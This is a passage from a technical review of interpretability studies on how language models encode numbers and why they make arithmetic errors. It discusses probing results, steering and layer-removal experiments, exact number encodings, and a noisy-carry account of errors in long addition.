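In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu and colleagues ran a related test on seven models with numbers of up to six digits. They trained linear probes to read residues from the hidden state at the last token in a middle layer. The table gives Cohen's kappa in percent, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Model | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 7 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
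| GPT-2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 98.1 | −1.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.0 | −1.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 99.7 | 97.7 | 98.1 | 96.3 | 88.4 | −0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99.8 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 92.1 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 92.1 | −0.5 |
| Mamba 2.8B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 2.7 |
| Falcon-Mamba 7B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.7 | −0.4 |

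Most of these scores require information from only the last token, so they don't show that the last vector combines information from the whole number. The residues modulo 2, 5 and 10 depend only on the last digit, which is always in the last token. The residue modulo 1,000 is the last three digits. Llama 3 groups digits from the left, so in a six-digit number such as 482917, the last token, 917, is that residue.

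Shorter numbers do require a digit from the first token. For example, Llama 3 splits 48291 into 482 and 91, and the number's residue modulo 1,000 is 291. However, if Fu and colleagues drew their numbers evenly from the whole range, nine out of ten have six digits. A probe that ignored the first token would then get about 91% right for the modulus 1,000 and 99% for 100. The Llama models score 88% to 92% for 1,000 and 96% to 99% for 100, so these results give almost no evidence of aggregation.

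The GPT-2 results are more informative because its tokenizer has single tokens for only 819 of the numbers from 0 to 999 and splits longer numbers into groups of varying length. When the last token has only two digits, the residue modulo 1,000 also depends on a digit from the token before. If a fifth of the numbers ended this way, a probe that ignored earlier tokens could get no more than about 82% right, well below GPT-2's 98.1%. GPT-2 therefore probably carries digits across at least one token boundary, which agrees with the 99% that Štefánik and colleagues found for the neighbouring group in Llama.

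The residue modulo 10,000 would be a better test for Llama, because it depends on the last four digits and a three-digit token can't contain them all. Fu and colleagues state that this residue is also readable but give no scores for it.

The residue modulo 7 depends on every digit. Because 1,001 is divisible by 7, a six-digit number has the same residue as its last three digits minus its first three. For 482,917, this difference is 917 − 482 = 435, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. A vector that held both three-digit groups would therefore contain enough information to determine the residue. But in the same seven models, linear probes can hardly read this residue even from single-token numbers, where no information can be lost between tokens, so the failure at 7 doesn't show that a group is missing.

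### Numbers above a million

Few studies have examined how models internally represent numbers above a million. Apart from the test by Štefánik and colleagues, the main ones are by Zhu and colleagues, who used numbers of up to ten digits, and Yuchi and colleagues, who used up to nine. Both focused on a number's size, which takes much less information to represent than its exact digits.

Mistral-7B uses one token per digit, so the first digit of a nine-digit number is eight positions before the last. Yuchi and colleagues ran tests that included numbers of this length, and their probe estimated a number's size from the vector at its last token with a median error of 2.3%. An estimate that close requires the number's length and roughly its first two digits. The narrow prompt format helped the probe, but a coarse summary evidently reaches the last token from further back than exact digit groups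 do in Llama 3.2 1B.

Suppose a single model's hidden state at 668, the last token of 482,917,305,668, encoded both the last six digits exactly and the number's size to within 2.3%, or about 11 billion either way. About 22,000 numbers in that range end in 305668, so the vector would leave most of the digits between the beginning and the last six undetermined.

Yuchi and colleagues also trained a probe to read the ratio of two numbers from the hidden state at the end of a question asking which is larger. At every ratio they tested, this probe compared the numbers more accurately than separate readings of their sizes did. So the model combines information about both numbers at one position, but only in the form needed for this comparison, which rarely depends on the last digits.

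### Does the model need the whole number in one vector?

One could argue from these results that lost digits cause arithmetic errors. The last token of a long number keeps information about the token just before it but little exact information about the rest, so the model would get sums wrong because it lacks the digits it needs. The declining precision that Zhu and colleagues found along eight-digit numbers would fit this account.

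When the model begins its answer, attention can still fetch an earlier group of digits, such as 482, directly from the hidden state at that group's position. The model therefore may not calculate from the hidden state at the last token of each number, as the argument assumes.

The assumption is false for four-digit addition in Mistral-7B. Patching by Zhu and colleagues showed that the model takes each digit from its own position.

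In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested more directly how much information must pass between token positions before the model calculates. They had Llama 3 8B solve problems such as 42 + 20 + 15. For the first 15 of its 32 layers, they kept information about the other numbers out of each position by replacing the hidden state at each token with an average over many problems that had the same token in that place but different numbers elsewhere. The average for 20 still encodes 20 and the fact that it is part of a sum, but nothing about 42.

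They then let the last token of the problem attend to the others in only two layers. Llama still solved 99.5% of the problems it had solved before. It can therefore leave three numbers at their own positions for half of its layers and collect them all shortly before using them.

The same restrictions reduced accuracy more in other tests. Llama 3 8B kept 85% of its correct answers for sums of two numbers and 71% for products, and Llama 3.1 8B kept only 50% for products. Mamidanna and colleagues had chosen the layers using sums of three numbers, so other tasks may need the information at different layers. All the numbers were between 0 and 100 and one token long. The experiment shows that late collection can work, but three small numbers are much easier to hold in the final vector than two 12-digit ones.

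For long sums, however, the final vector needs to hold only part of the information at a time. Llama 3 writes the sum of two 12-digit numbers in groups of three digits. For each group, it needs the matching parts of the two inputs and the carry from the right, and it can fetch new parts for the next group. Qwen3-4B, which writes one digit at a time, appears to work this way when it adds three 10-digit numbers. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) could read the total of the current column from the hidden state at each digit of the answer, so attention had brought together digits from three distant positions.

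Splitting numbers can help a model learn. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on nine-digit addition with three digits per token, and the models reached near-perfect accuracy on new problems. On six-digit addition, the model developed readable residues modulo 2, 5 and 10 with three digits per token, but not when most six-digit numbers had their own token. The researchers think this is because a model with split numbers has to compute each output token as a sum modulo 1,000, which pushes it towards a circular code. Methods that deliberately pack a long number into one vector have to provide such a structure another way.

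Some tasks require the model to combine a number's digits. To give the remainder after division by 7 in one step, it must use information from the whole number, though it could combine that information at the answer's position. Combining digits is harder in multiplication than in addition because a single digit of the product can depend on many pairs of input digits.

### Digits the model cannot reach

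A model can encode a digit perfectly at its own position and still fail to use it in a calculation. Attention has to select the right token among many similar ones, and the hidden state for a group of digits only partly identifies where the group sits in the number, because its place value depends on the digits that follow.

The misaligned sums that Bie and colleagues found in leading models look like failures of this kind. They counted an answer as misaligned only if at least its first six digits matched the sum obtained by shifting one of the two numbers. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002% of the time, yet 8,624 wrong answers did. To produce six such digits in a row, the model has to read and add the digits correctly, so its only error is pairing the wrong ones.

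*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) proposes a broader explanation, in which models pay some attention to irrelevant tokens and the resulting small errors add up over a long calculation. One of its tests has models multiply 7,869 by numbers of increasing length. To help models attend to the right digits, the paper proposes a prompt that has them rewrite each number as a polynomial, with a power of x marking each digit's place. Any improvement from this prompt would be hard to interpret, because the prompt also makes models write out intermediate steps.

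Probing the last input token cannot distinguish a missing digit from an unreachable one. Doing so requires intervening on the paths the information takes, and two existing methods for this could be extended to long numbers.

The averaging method of Mamidanna and colleagues could remove from each position any information about the rest of its number. In 305,917,482,668, for instance, it would replace the hidden state at 668 with the average over many 12-digit numbers that end in 668. The position would keep its own group and its place in the number but lose 305, 917 and 482. If accuracy on long sums stays the same, the model does not depend on any input vector that holds the whole number. The reverse test would leave the hidden states alone and block attention from the answer to every token of each number except the last. If the model calculates with the last vector, accuracy should fall only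 slightly.

*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) uses two kinds of patch to test when information moves to the last token of an addition problem. It takes two problems that the model solves correctly and copies hidden states from the first into the second, either at the last token or at all the tokens before it. Then it counts how often the model gives the first problem's answer. As long as patching the earlier tokens changes the answer, the model still depends on what is stored there. Once only the last-token patch works, the necessary information has reached the last token.

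To find the cause of an individual wrong answer, a researcher would also have to probe the position where the model writes the wrong digit. If the input digits it needs are readable at their own tokens but not at that position, attention probably failed to deliver them, and patching them in should correct the answer. If they are readable at that position and the answer is still wrong, the error is more likely in how the model combines them or in the carry. None of these studies has applied the blocking tests to numbers that span several tokens.

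## Whether sharper number representations reduce arithmetic errors

Lost precision could cause a wrong answer at three points. The model may represent an input number imprecisely, so that it calculates with 418 instead of 417. It may represent both inputs well but compute an imprecise or wrong result. Or it may have the right result in a hidden state and still write the wrong token.

These failures should produce different probe results. Take 417 + 258 = 675. If the model represents 417 as 418, a probe at that token should decode 418, the answer should be 676, and the model should make the same substitution in other problems with 417. If the calculation fails, probes should decode both operands correctly but not find 675 in any layer. If the conversion into tokens fails, a probe should find 675 in some layer even though the model writes a different number.

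Repairing an error helps to locate it, but only if the repair contains no information about the answer. If the correct sum is 675, inserting 675 into a late layer may correct the model's answer wherever the error arose.

### Errors with misread operands

In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues had models add numbers below 500 and subtract numbers below 1,000, without solved examples. For every wrong answer, they checked whether their sinusoidal probe misread either operand's looked-up vector. The table gives the error rates and the share of errors with at least one misread operand.

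| Model | Addition errors | With a misread operand | Subtraction errors | With a misread operand |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OLMo 2 1B | 22.21% | 39.12% | 28.08% | 9.06% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.12% | 21.34% | 0.36% | 29.51% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.21% | 41.22% | 0.17% | 26.83% |
| Llama 3 1B | 2.58% | 4.61% | 1.42% | 0.39% |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.45% | 1.24% | 0.15% | 1.04% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.24% | 8.01% | 0.01% | 0.00% |

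In the Llama models, the probe read both operands correctly in at least 92% of the errors. So imprecise looked-up vectors can explain only a small part of these models' mistakes, though later layers could still lose precision.

Kadlčík and colleagues do not report what share of all problems, right or wrong, contain a misread number, so the higher shares for OLMo are hard to interpret. If the probe misread 5% of the numbers, about 10% of all pairs would contain a misread number by chance.

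For Llama 3 1B, the error rate on sums with misread numbers can be estimated, because the probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. Only 4 occurs in the addition problems. It appears in 0.4% of the possible pairs but in 4.61% of the errors. If the problems covered all pairs evenly, Llama got about 30% of the sums that included the number 4 wrong, compared with 2.5% of the others.

Subtraction shows no such link. The numbers 4, 977 and 999 appear in 0.6% of the possible pairs but in only 0.39% of the errors. Even if all those errors involved the 4, Llama would have got less than 3% of the subtractions with a 4 wrong. An imprecise vector for 4 should have caused errors in both addition and subtraction, so something specific to addition probably contributes to the addition errors. It would help to know how often Llama fails on sums with 3 or 5, whose vectors the probe reads correctly.

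The probe itself may be at fault for some of these four numbers. For numbers near either end of the 0 to 999 range, a probe has few neighbours on one side to learn from. Štefánik and colleagues later suspected that their newer sinusoidal probe has a blind spot at zero.

### Aligning four vectors with the wave pattern

Kadlčík and colleagues then kept the trained probe fixed and adjusted the vectors of these four numbers in Llama 3 1B step by step until the probe decoded each number correctly. This moved the four vectors towards the pattern that the other numbers follow. They then tested the model on problems in which one of the four numbers was an operand or the answer.

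After the repair, the error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0% in addition and from 8.5% to 7.7% in multiplication. Only the vectors changed, so this is causal evidence, unlike the error counts. The repair also contained no information about any particular answer. But about three quarters of the addition errors remained, and Kadlčík and colleagues describe the experiment's scale as anecdotal.

Reading operands more precisely may not explain all of the gain. This Llama model uses the same vector to read a token and to score it as a possible output, so the change could also have helped it output 977 or 999. A control that moved the vectors of correctly read numbers by similar distances would show whether the alignment itself matters. Kadlčík and colleagues report no such control.

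### How often a number occurs

Imprecise vectors and arithmetic errors could also share a cause. A model may learn worse vectors for numbers that are rare in its training text and get less practice calculating with those numbers. Ni describes the vectors of rare numbers as noisy and cites evidence that arithmetic accuracy follows the operands' frequency in training text much more closely than it follows model size.

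The misread numbers in Llama 3 1B include 0 and 4, which are among the most common numbers in text, so rarity is a poor explanation for the errors. By training on randomized numbers with unchanged frequencies, Fu and colleagues showed that frequency also doesn't determine how well a model learns a number's structure. In the same experiments, residues modulo 5 and 10 became much harder to read when each training sequence contained at most two numbers, but a limit of eight made little difference. The model evidently learns these residues partly from how numbers appear together.

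*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested whether text embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector for uses such as search, handle common numbers better. It grouped numbers by the length of the vectors the models look up for them, because common tokens tend to have shorter vectors. The models were not clearly and consistently better on the common numbers. This is weak evidence about arithmetic errors, because these models do not write answers and vector length is only a rough proxy for frequency.

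Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-2 small the number vectors of a trained model and found that the vectors clearly matter when a model learns arithmetic. This doesn't show that imprecise vectors cause a trained model's remaining errors, since its vectors already contain the useful periodic components.

### Is the right result present when the answer is wrong?

Štefánik and colleagues gave models prompts such as "The result of 12 + 7 is", covering all four basic operations, and trained probes at every layer to read the correct result rather than the operands.

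For Llama 3.2 3B, the table shows how often the sinusoidal probe of at least one layer gave the correct result, with problems separated by whether the model's written answer was right.

| Operation | Right answers | Result readable when the answer is right | Result readable when the answer is wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Addition | 100% | 98.6% | – |
| Subtraction | 99.8% | almost 100% | 56.8% |
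| Multiplication | 90.4% | 73.9% | 26.3% |
| Division | 5.9% | 94.1% | 94.4% |

In multiplication, the correct result was almost three times as likely to be readable when the model answered correctly as when it answered incorrectly. Štefánik and colleagues suggest that the model's accuracy may depend on how well it maintains the sinusoidal pattern. They also observed that this pattern was clearer in Llama 3.2 1B's final hidden states after addition than after multiplication.

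But the difference in readability would appear even if imprecision caused none of the errors. Suppose the model multiplies 23 by 31 and gets 703 instead of 713. Even if it represents 703 with perfect precision, a probe for the correct result will fail. Researchers would also have to probe for the number the model wrote to distinguish an imprecise result from a precise but wrong one.

In 26.1% of the multiplications that the model answered correctly, no layer's probe found the product, so the probes also miss some results that the model must have.

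The readable results behind wrong answers suggest that some failures happen after the calculation. This fits what Feucht and colleagues found with month questions, where Llama 3.1 8B often had the correct sum but did not convert it into the right month. But the percentages may overestimate conversion errors. A result counts as readable if a probe at any layer finds it, so the probes have many chances to be right by luck, especially when there are few possible answers. The 56.8% for subtraction also covers few problems, because the model got only 0.2% of subtractions wrong.

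### Removing layers that damage the result

Štefánik and colleagues also measured how far the probe's reading was from the correct result at each layer. The distance mostly shrank through the layers, but some layers increased it. In more than 10% of division problems, the probe could read the correct result before layer 5 but read a wrong one after it.

They then removed such layers from the model one at a time, three for multiplication and three for division, and accuracy improved in four of the six cases. Removing layer 4 raised multiplication accuracy from 90.38% to 92.91%. In division, removing any one of the three layers eliminated between 27% and 64% of the errors, which implies that accuracy rose from 5.9% to between about 31% and 66%.

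Unlike steering with the right answer, this repair gives the model no new information, because it only removes a layer. The size of the gain on division suggests that Llama could already solve many of the problems but that something late in the process stopped it from writing the answers. The original score may also partly reflect how the model continues this particular prompt. Štefánik and colleagues caution that the probes found hardly any correct results in the lower layers overall, which limits how widely the method can apply.

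### Steering towards the right answer

In another experiment, Štefánik and colleagues steered hidden states towards the sinusoidal pattern of the correct result. They prepared one artificial vector for each number from 0 to 999, adjusting it until the probe read that number. When a model was about to give a wrong answer, they mixed its hidden state h with the artificial vector e for the correct result y:

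h′ = α · h + (1 − α) · e(y)

With α = 1 the hidden state stays the same, and with α = 0 the artificial vector replaces it completely. Steering was tested in the upper layers of three models, and the best α was reported for each layer and operation. At the best layers, steering corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and up to 42% of division errors.

These repairs use the right answer, which the model did not have. If the model computed 703 for 23 × 31, for example, steering replaced part of that result with the correct answer, 713. The experiment shows that later layers can read a number from the sinusoidal pattern, but not that an imprecise pattern caused the errors.

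A fairer test would sharpen the number in the hidden state without using the correct answer. The researcher would read a number from the hidden state with the probe, then steer towards the exact pattern for that number. If the correct answer is 713 and the model represents it imprecisely, this should help. If the model instead has a precise representation of 703, steering towards 703 will leave the answer wrong. The probe would need to read the model's own result reliably, which is harder than detecting that an error is likely.

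### Encoding a number exactly in one vector

Researchers can also avoid learned number vectors and supply precise ones. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FoNE*, turn each number into a single vector with a fixed formula. FoNE stands for Fourier Number Embedding. It gives the number a position on circles of period 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, with one circle for each digit. For 4,738 this works as follows:

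| Period | Residue | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 8 | 288° | 0.309 | −0.951 |
| 100 | 38 | 136.8° | −0.729 | 0.685 |
| 1,000 | 738 | 265.7° | −0.075 | −0.997 |
| 10,000 | 4,738 | 170.6° | −0.986 | 0.164 |

The eight cosines and sines form the number's encoding. A placeholder token replaces the number in the text. The method pads the encoding with zeros to the width of the model's vectors and adds it to the placeholder's vector. To encode decimal places, it uses additional circles with periods of 1, 0.1 and so on.

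As with the circles that models learn themselves, the shorter periods let the network read the longest circle less precisely.

In FoNE, the network receives a number as a periodic code but has to produce its answer as a digit code. For each digit, two components of the final hidden state form a point, and the output is the digit whose position on a ten-position circle best matches that point. For example, the tens digit of 4,738 is 3, which sits at 108° on this output circle, while the input angle for period 100 is 136.8°.

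Zhou and colleagues used the Llama 3.2 1B architecture to train models of various sizes from scratch on arithmetic alone. They compared FoNE with ordinary tokens and with xVal, an older method that multiplies one learned vector by the number's value. The table gives the percentage of exact answers. The additions used numbers of up to six digits, three of them after the decimal point, and the subtractions used whole numbers of up to five digits. The multiplication results appear to be for factors of up to four digits, because the longest number had eight.

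| Encoding | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FoNE | 100 | 100 | 98.56 |
| One token per digit | 99.85 | 99.71 | 81.21 |
| Up to three digits per token | 97.94 | 91.66 | 8.05 |
| xVal | 0.44 | 3.41 | 0 |

xVal is a case where the representation is too coarse. It encodes a number's size linearly, so even small errors change the last digits.

The differences between the other three methods have another cause. Separate digit tokens and tokens of up to three digits both identify every number exactly, so FoNE gives the network the same information about the operands, but in a form it learns from more easily. On decimal addition, FoNE needed 6,400 training examples to reach 99% accuracy, while the ordinary tokens needed 409,600.

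An exact number representation can still be hard for a model to use. Zhou and colleagues tested one that stored each digit as the value of one component, so 567 became the list 5, 6, 7. On decimal addition, its best accuracy was 99.3% after 100 passes through the training data, while FoNE did better after six. The model using the digit list often wrote 9 as 8 or the reverse, and numbers such as 888,888 and 999,999 became almost indistinguishable when the network rescaled their vectors. Poor separation between operands can therefore cause errors, and FoNE reduces them by representing digits on circles.

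For longer numbers, Zhou and colleagues split the digits into groups of five, encoded each group with FoNE and joined the results into one vector. An eight-layer network trained on additions of up to 60 digits produced the whole sum in one pass, with an average accuracy of 97.42%. One vector can therefore represent a 60-digit number precisely enough for mostly correct addition. The result doesn't show that models trained on ordinary text represent long numbers this way.

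### Adding exact vectors to a trained model

*ANI* (Jeon and Hwang, 2026) tested exact vectors in models already trained on text. The method, Adaptive Numerical Injection, keeps the ordinary tokens. In Qwen3-8B, it adds a FoNE vector for the whole number to the hidden state at the number's last token, after layer 24. A small network first classifies the number as a quantity or a label, as in "Room 505", and adds the vector only for quantities.

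The table compares ANI with ordinary further training on the same data. It gives the percentage of exact answers on 100 arithmetic problems for each number length.

| Digits | Qwen3-8B before training | Further training | ANI |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 75 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 48 | 95 | 98 |
| 6 | 6 | 88 | 88 |
| 8 | 0 | 73 | 67 |
| 10 | 0 | 44 | 68 |
| 12 | 0 | 50 | 82 |

Most of the improvement over the original model comes from further training, which leaves the number tokens unchanged, so the original model's failure at six or more digits doesn't show that its tokens lacked the necessary information. ANI has no clear benefit up to eight digits, and its small deficit at eight could be due to chance. Its advantage at 10 and 12 digits is too large to be due to chance.

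Jeon and Hwang attribute this advantage to restoring information that a model loses when a number spans many tokens. This explanation is doubtful because ANI gained most on 12-digit whole numbers, whose first two digits are missing from the FoNE vectors. The vectors they used cover only ten digits before the decimal point. The model can still get the missing digits from the original tokens, and the added vector may help in some other way, such as by marking where the number ends. Adding the vector of a wrong number would test whether the model uses the digits in it.

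On MATH, a set of competition problems that models solve with written reasoning, more precise number representations did not reliably improve accuracy. Qwen3-8B scored 55.18% after ordinary further training, 55.08% with FoNE in place of the number tokens, 58.32% with the much coarser xVal and 58.76% with ANI. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, xVal did worse than ordinary further training. Solving these problems depends on much more than reading numbers precisely, so the scores are weak evidence about errors in single calculations.

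### Errors that remain when the input is exact

Zhou and colleagues' model, which receives exact operands through FoNE, got 1.44% of its products wrong but none of its sums. Because the operands were exact, the multiplication errors come from the calculation or the output.

Kreitner and colleagues explain the difference mathematically. Addition by rotation works on each circle separately, without carrying. Multiplying a number x by y means rotating y times by the angle of x, which also multiplies any error in that angle by y. For 4,738 × 6,215 on the circle of period 10, the network would have to turn by 288° 6,215 times. That ends at 0°, which represents the correct last digit, 0. An error of 0.01° in the starting angle would grow to about 62°, nearly two digits too far.

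A network can avoid this growth by recovering the digits first. Kreitner and colleagues argue that it must decode both factors into digits, multiply and add the digits column by column, carry, and convert the result back into angles. When numbers can have decimal places, any digit of a factor can affect any digit of the product, so the network needs every digit of both factors to compute each part of the result. For whole numbers, the last digit is easier because it depends only on the factors' last digits.

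They also tried encoding the logarithm of each number on circles. Multiplication then becomes addition of angles, but ordinary addition becomes hard. They tried and failed to build a model that switches between the two encodings.

The BitTokens encoding uses the 64 bits that computers usually use to store decimal numbers. It writes 4,738 as about 1.157 × 2¹² and gives each bit of the sign, the exponent and the leading factor its own component, set to −1 or 1. It also includes the bits of 1/4,738 to make division easier. A network can use each bit directly, without decoding an angle.

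Kreitner and colleagues trained small language models on text and on 30 million examples of each arithmetic task, with numbers of up to 15 significant digits. Models using FoNE learned addition but struggled with multiplication and division, while models using BitTokens were nearly perfect at all three. Zhou and colleagues had earlier reported much better multiplication results with FoNE, but they used shorter whole numbers and trained each model on only one task.

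Both encodings specify the operands precisely, so operand precision cannot explain why FoNE did worse. The form of the encoding affects how hard the calculation is to learn. All the models, including those with BitTokens, did poorly on powers and standard deviations, which need several operations in a row, even when they trained on one of these tasks alone. On the mean of a list, which also needs several operations, models with ordinary number tokens beat all the single-vector methods. Kreitner and colleagues say this is because such models write an answer over several passes, refining it digit by digit, while a single-vector model has to finish the calculation in one pass.

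## Carrying as a noisy estimate in long addition

A model that represents every input digit exactly can still get a long sum wrong, because it has to estimate each carry before reaching the columns that produce it. Wen and colleagues propose that this estimate is a continuous quantity with some error, and that most wrong digits occur when the error pushes the estimate past a whole number.

Wen and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, on 10,000 sums of three 10-digit numbers. The model wrote only the answer and always chose its highest-scoring token. They stopped each answer at the first wrong digit, so every hidden state they examined followed only correct digits. They mostly analyzed the hidden state after the last layer, just before the model wrote the fifth digit.

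### Column sums and the carry potential

The column sum is the total of the input digits in one column. The answer digit is the last digit of the column sum plus the carry. For three inputs, the column sum is between 0 and 27, and the carry is 0, 1 or 2.

The carry potential Φ is the total of all columns further right, in units of the current column:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1,000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the next column to the right, r₂ the sum of the one after that, and so on. Rounding Φ down gives the carry. Potentials of 1.02 and 1.98 both give a carry of 1, but the first is just above 1 and the second is just below 2.

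In the noisy quantization model, as Wen and colleagues call their proposal, the network rounds down Φ + ε instead of Φ. The error ε follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, the chance of a wrong carry is

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where Q(z) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity exceeds its mean by more than z standard deviations. The first term covers carries that are too small and the second covers carries that are too large. The table gives the chance of an error for three values of σ, all of which come up below.

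| Distance from Φ to the nearest whole number | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.12 | σ = 0.25 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 16% | 34% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 20% | 34% |
| 0.25 | under 0.001% | 1.9% | 16% |
| 0.5 | practically 0 | 0.003% | 4.6% |

The noise ε does not vary from run to run. It stands for differences between problems that Φ does not explain.

### A false carry

Wen and colleagues give one example of a model's mistake. For 651507672825 + 369229089834 + 294552136401, the correct sum is 1,315,288,899,060, but the model wrote 1,315,289,000,060. The first six digits are right, but the seventh, in the millions column, should be 8, not 9.

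| Column | Input digits | Column sum | Contribution to Φ |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Millions | 7, 9, 2 | 18 | – |
| Hundred thousands | 6, 0, 1 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Ten thousands | 7, 8, 3 | 18 | 0.18 |
| Thousands | 2, 9, 6 | 17 | 0.017 |
| Hundreds | 8, 8, 4 | 20 | 0.002 |
| Tens | 2, 3, 0 | 5 | 0.00005 |
| Units | 5, 4, 1 | 10 | 0.00001 |

The contributions add up to 0.899, so the true carry is 0 and the correct digit is 8, the last digit of 18. The model wrote 9, as if the carry were 1. With σ = 0.05, the value fitted to Qwen3-4B, the threshold at 1 is two standard deviations above 0.899, and the formula gives this mistake a probability of about 2%.

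These inputs have 12 digits, although Wen and colleagues describe the dataset as 10-digit numbers. The example may come from the 12-digit sums they gave to the larger Qwen3-8B. They fitted about the same σ to that model, so the calculation would not change.

The model could have made this error by using the wrong column, since the digits in the ten-thousands column sum to 18 and would have produced a carry of 1. Reading one digit in the hundred-thousands column as one too high would not have been enough, because Φ would have been 0.999, still below 1. The formula treats both misreading a digit and using the wrong column as noise.

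After the wrong 9, the model wrote 000 where the correct sum has 899. If the remaining digits had been correct, the answer would have been a million too high, but it is only 101,000 too high. The later digits partly offset the false carry. This is a good reason to exclude digits after the first error from the analysis.

### Where the errors fall

When Wen and colleagues sorted the digits by carry potential, error rates rose steeply near 1 and 2 and were lowest about halfway between whole numbers. The formula with σ ≈ 0.05 fitted this pattern with an R² of 0.80. The fit covers only answers that were off by one and leaves out ranges of Φ with few examples. In a separate count, 657 of 705 wrong digits (93%) were off by one.

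The same pattern appeared in Qwen3-8B on 12-digit numbers (σ ≈ 0.05) and in Gemma 3 4B on 10-digit numbers (σ ≈ 0.07). It also appeared in a partly trained small network that was learning only addition. After full training, that network's hidden states formed more isolated clusters, so the noise may partly reflect incomplete learning.

The formula predicts where errors occur better than how many occur. In random sums of three numbers, all fractional parts of Φ are about equally likely, and averaging over them gives an error rate of about 0.8σ per digit, or 4% for σ = 0.05. At that rate, about two thirds of 10-digit sums should be entirely right, but Qwen3-4B got 28.1% right. Gemma 3 4B got 31.7%, against a prediction of about 56%. Only Qwen3-8B came close, with 56.3% against a prediction of about 61%. Using a single σ for all positions may hide some positions where the noise is much larger.

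Few digits were off by more than one, so errors other than carrying mistakes account for little of the gap. The formula also cannot explain errors like those Levy and Geva found in Llama 3 8B, such as 633 instead of 833. Bolton and colleagues found that the formula does not fit multiplication.

Digits at the ends of the answer have different error profiles from those in the middle. About 92% of random sums of three 10-digit numbers have 11 digits. In those sums, the leading digit is the carry out of the top column, and Wen and colleagues suggest that its error profile differs because fewer carries are possible there.

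They treat the tenth digit as the last one, but in an 11-digit answer it is the tens digit. Its carry potential depends only on the units column and is always a multiple of 0.1, so the smooth curve no longer applies. For the units digit, Φ is exactly 0, so the formula taken literally would give a 50% chance of error, even though nothing carries into that digit and a carry can't be negative.

Leading models also make mistakes near the threshold. In their tests of two-number addition, Bie and colleagues counted an error as a "close carry" if the first wrong digit was one too high and the column to its right summed to 9, or if the digit was one too low and that column summed to 10. These sums include the column's own incoming carry. In both cases, the carry potential Φ is between 0.9 and 1.1. Under the formula with σ = 0.05, about 98% of carry errors would occur when Φ is within 0.1 of a whole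 number.

Bie and colleagues found that 9,890 of the wrong answers they collected fitted this description, including most of those from Claude Opus 4.1. They did not examine hidden states, so their results support the claim about where the errors occur but not the claim that a continuous estimate causes them.

### Column sum or carry?

To find out which part of the calculation fails, Wen and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden state before the fifth digit.

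| What the probe reads | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| The digit the model is about to write | 98.8% |
| Last digit of the column sum | 98.6% |
| Carry | 96.8% |
| Correct digit | 94.9% |
| Carry potential, rounded down | 92.1% |

The column sum is easier to read than the carry. It can usually be recovered even when the answer is wrong. On a dataset in which half the digits were wrong, a more flexible probe identified the full column sum, from 0 to 27, in 89% of cases.

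The 92.1% for the carry potential cannot reflect the model's noise alone. Rounding down a value with σ = 0.05 gives the right carry about 96% of the time, while 92.1% corresponds to a σ of about 0.1. The probe, which had to predict Φ itself, probably adds errors.

In another test, they calculated each digit from two probe readings, one for the column sum and one for the carry potential, and replaced the model's digit when it differed from the calculated one. With this method, 86.7% of digits were correct. Supplying the true carry raised accuracy to 96.0%, while supplying the true column sum raised it only to 90.5%, so most of the remaining errors came from the carry.

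This comparison measures how well the probes can read the two quantities. It suggests that the model's mistakes have the same source, but the probes may simply be less suited to reading the carry.

The corrections worked better when they allowed for noise near the thresholds. Without tolerance, they reduced the share of entirely correct sums from 28.1% to 23.2%, because the probes overruled many correct digits. When the researchers accepted any carry within 0.12 of the estimated potential, the share rose to 33.0%. This fits the idea that carry readings near whole numbers are unreliable, but it is not strong evidence for the theory, because a single probe trained to predict the correct digit also raised the share to 30.0%.

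### Pushing the carry over the threshold

After Qwen3-4B's last layer, the hidden states form ten clusters, one for each digit the model can write next. Within a cluster, they separate by carry. States whose column sums end in the same digit lie along a path through neighbouring clusters, roughly in order of carry potential. For sums ending in 3, for example, the path runs from the cluster for 3 (carry 0) through 4 (carry 1) to 5 (carry 2). Wen and colleagues saw these paths in two-dimensional maps, then confirmed the order using distances in the full 2,560-dimensional space.

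The paths break between the clusters for 9 and 0, so the digits at the last layer do not lie on a closed circle like the one Levy and Geva's probes use. The error formula does not account for this break and predicts the same error rate whether a carry turns 3 into 4 or 9 into 0. Comparing the error rates in these two cases would test whether the shape of the path affects them.

To see whether the position on a path affects the answer, the researchers shifted hidden states along the direction from the average state for 4 with a carry of 1 to the average state for 5 with a carry of 2. For four examples, they report how far the state had been shifted when the answer changed.

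| Carry potential | Correct digit | Digit the model wrote | Shift that changed the answer |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.62 | 4 | 4 | +0.5 |
| 1.96 | 4 | 5 | −0.1 |
| 2.00 | 5 | 4 | +0.3 |
| 2.36 | 5 | 5 | −0.5 |

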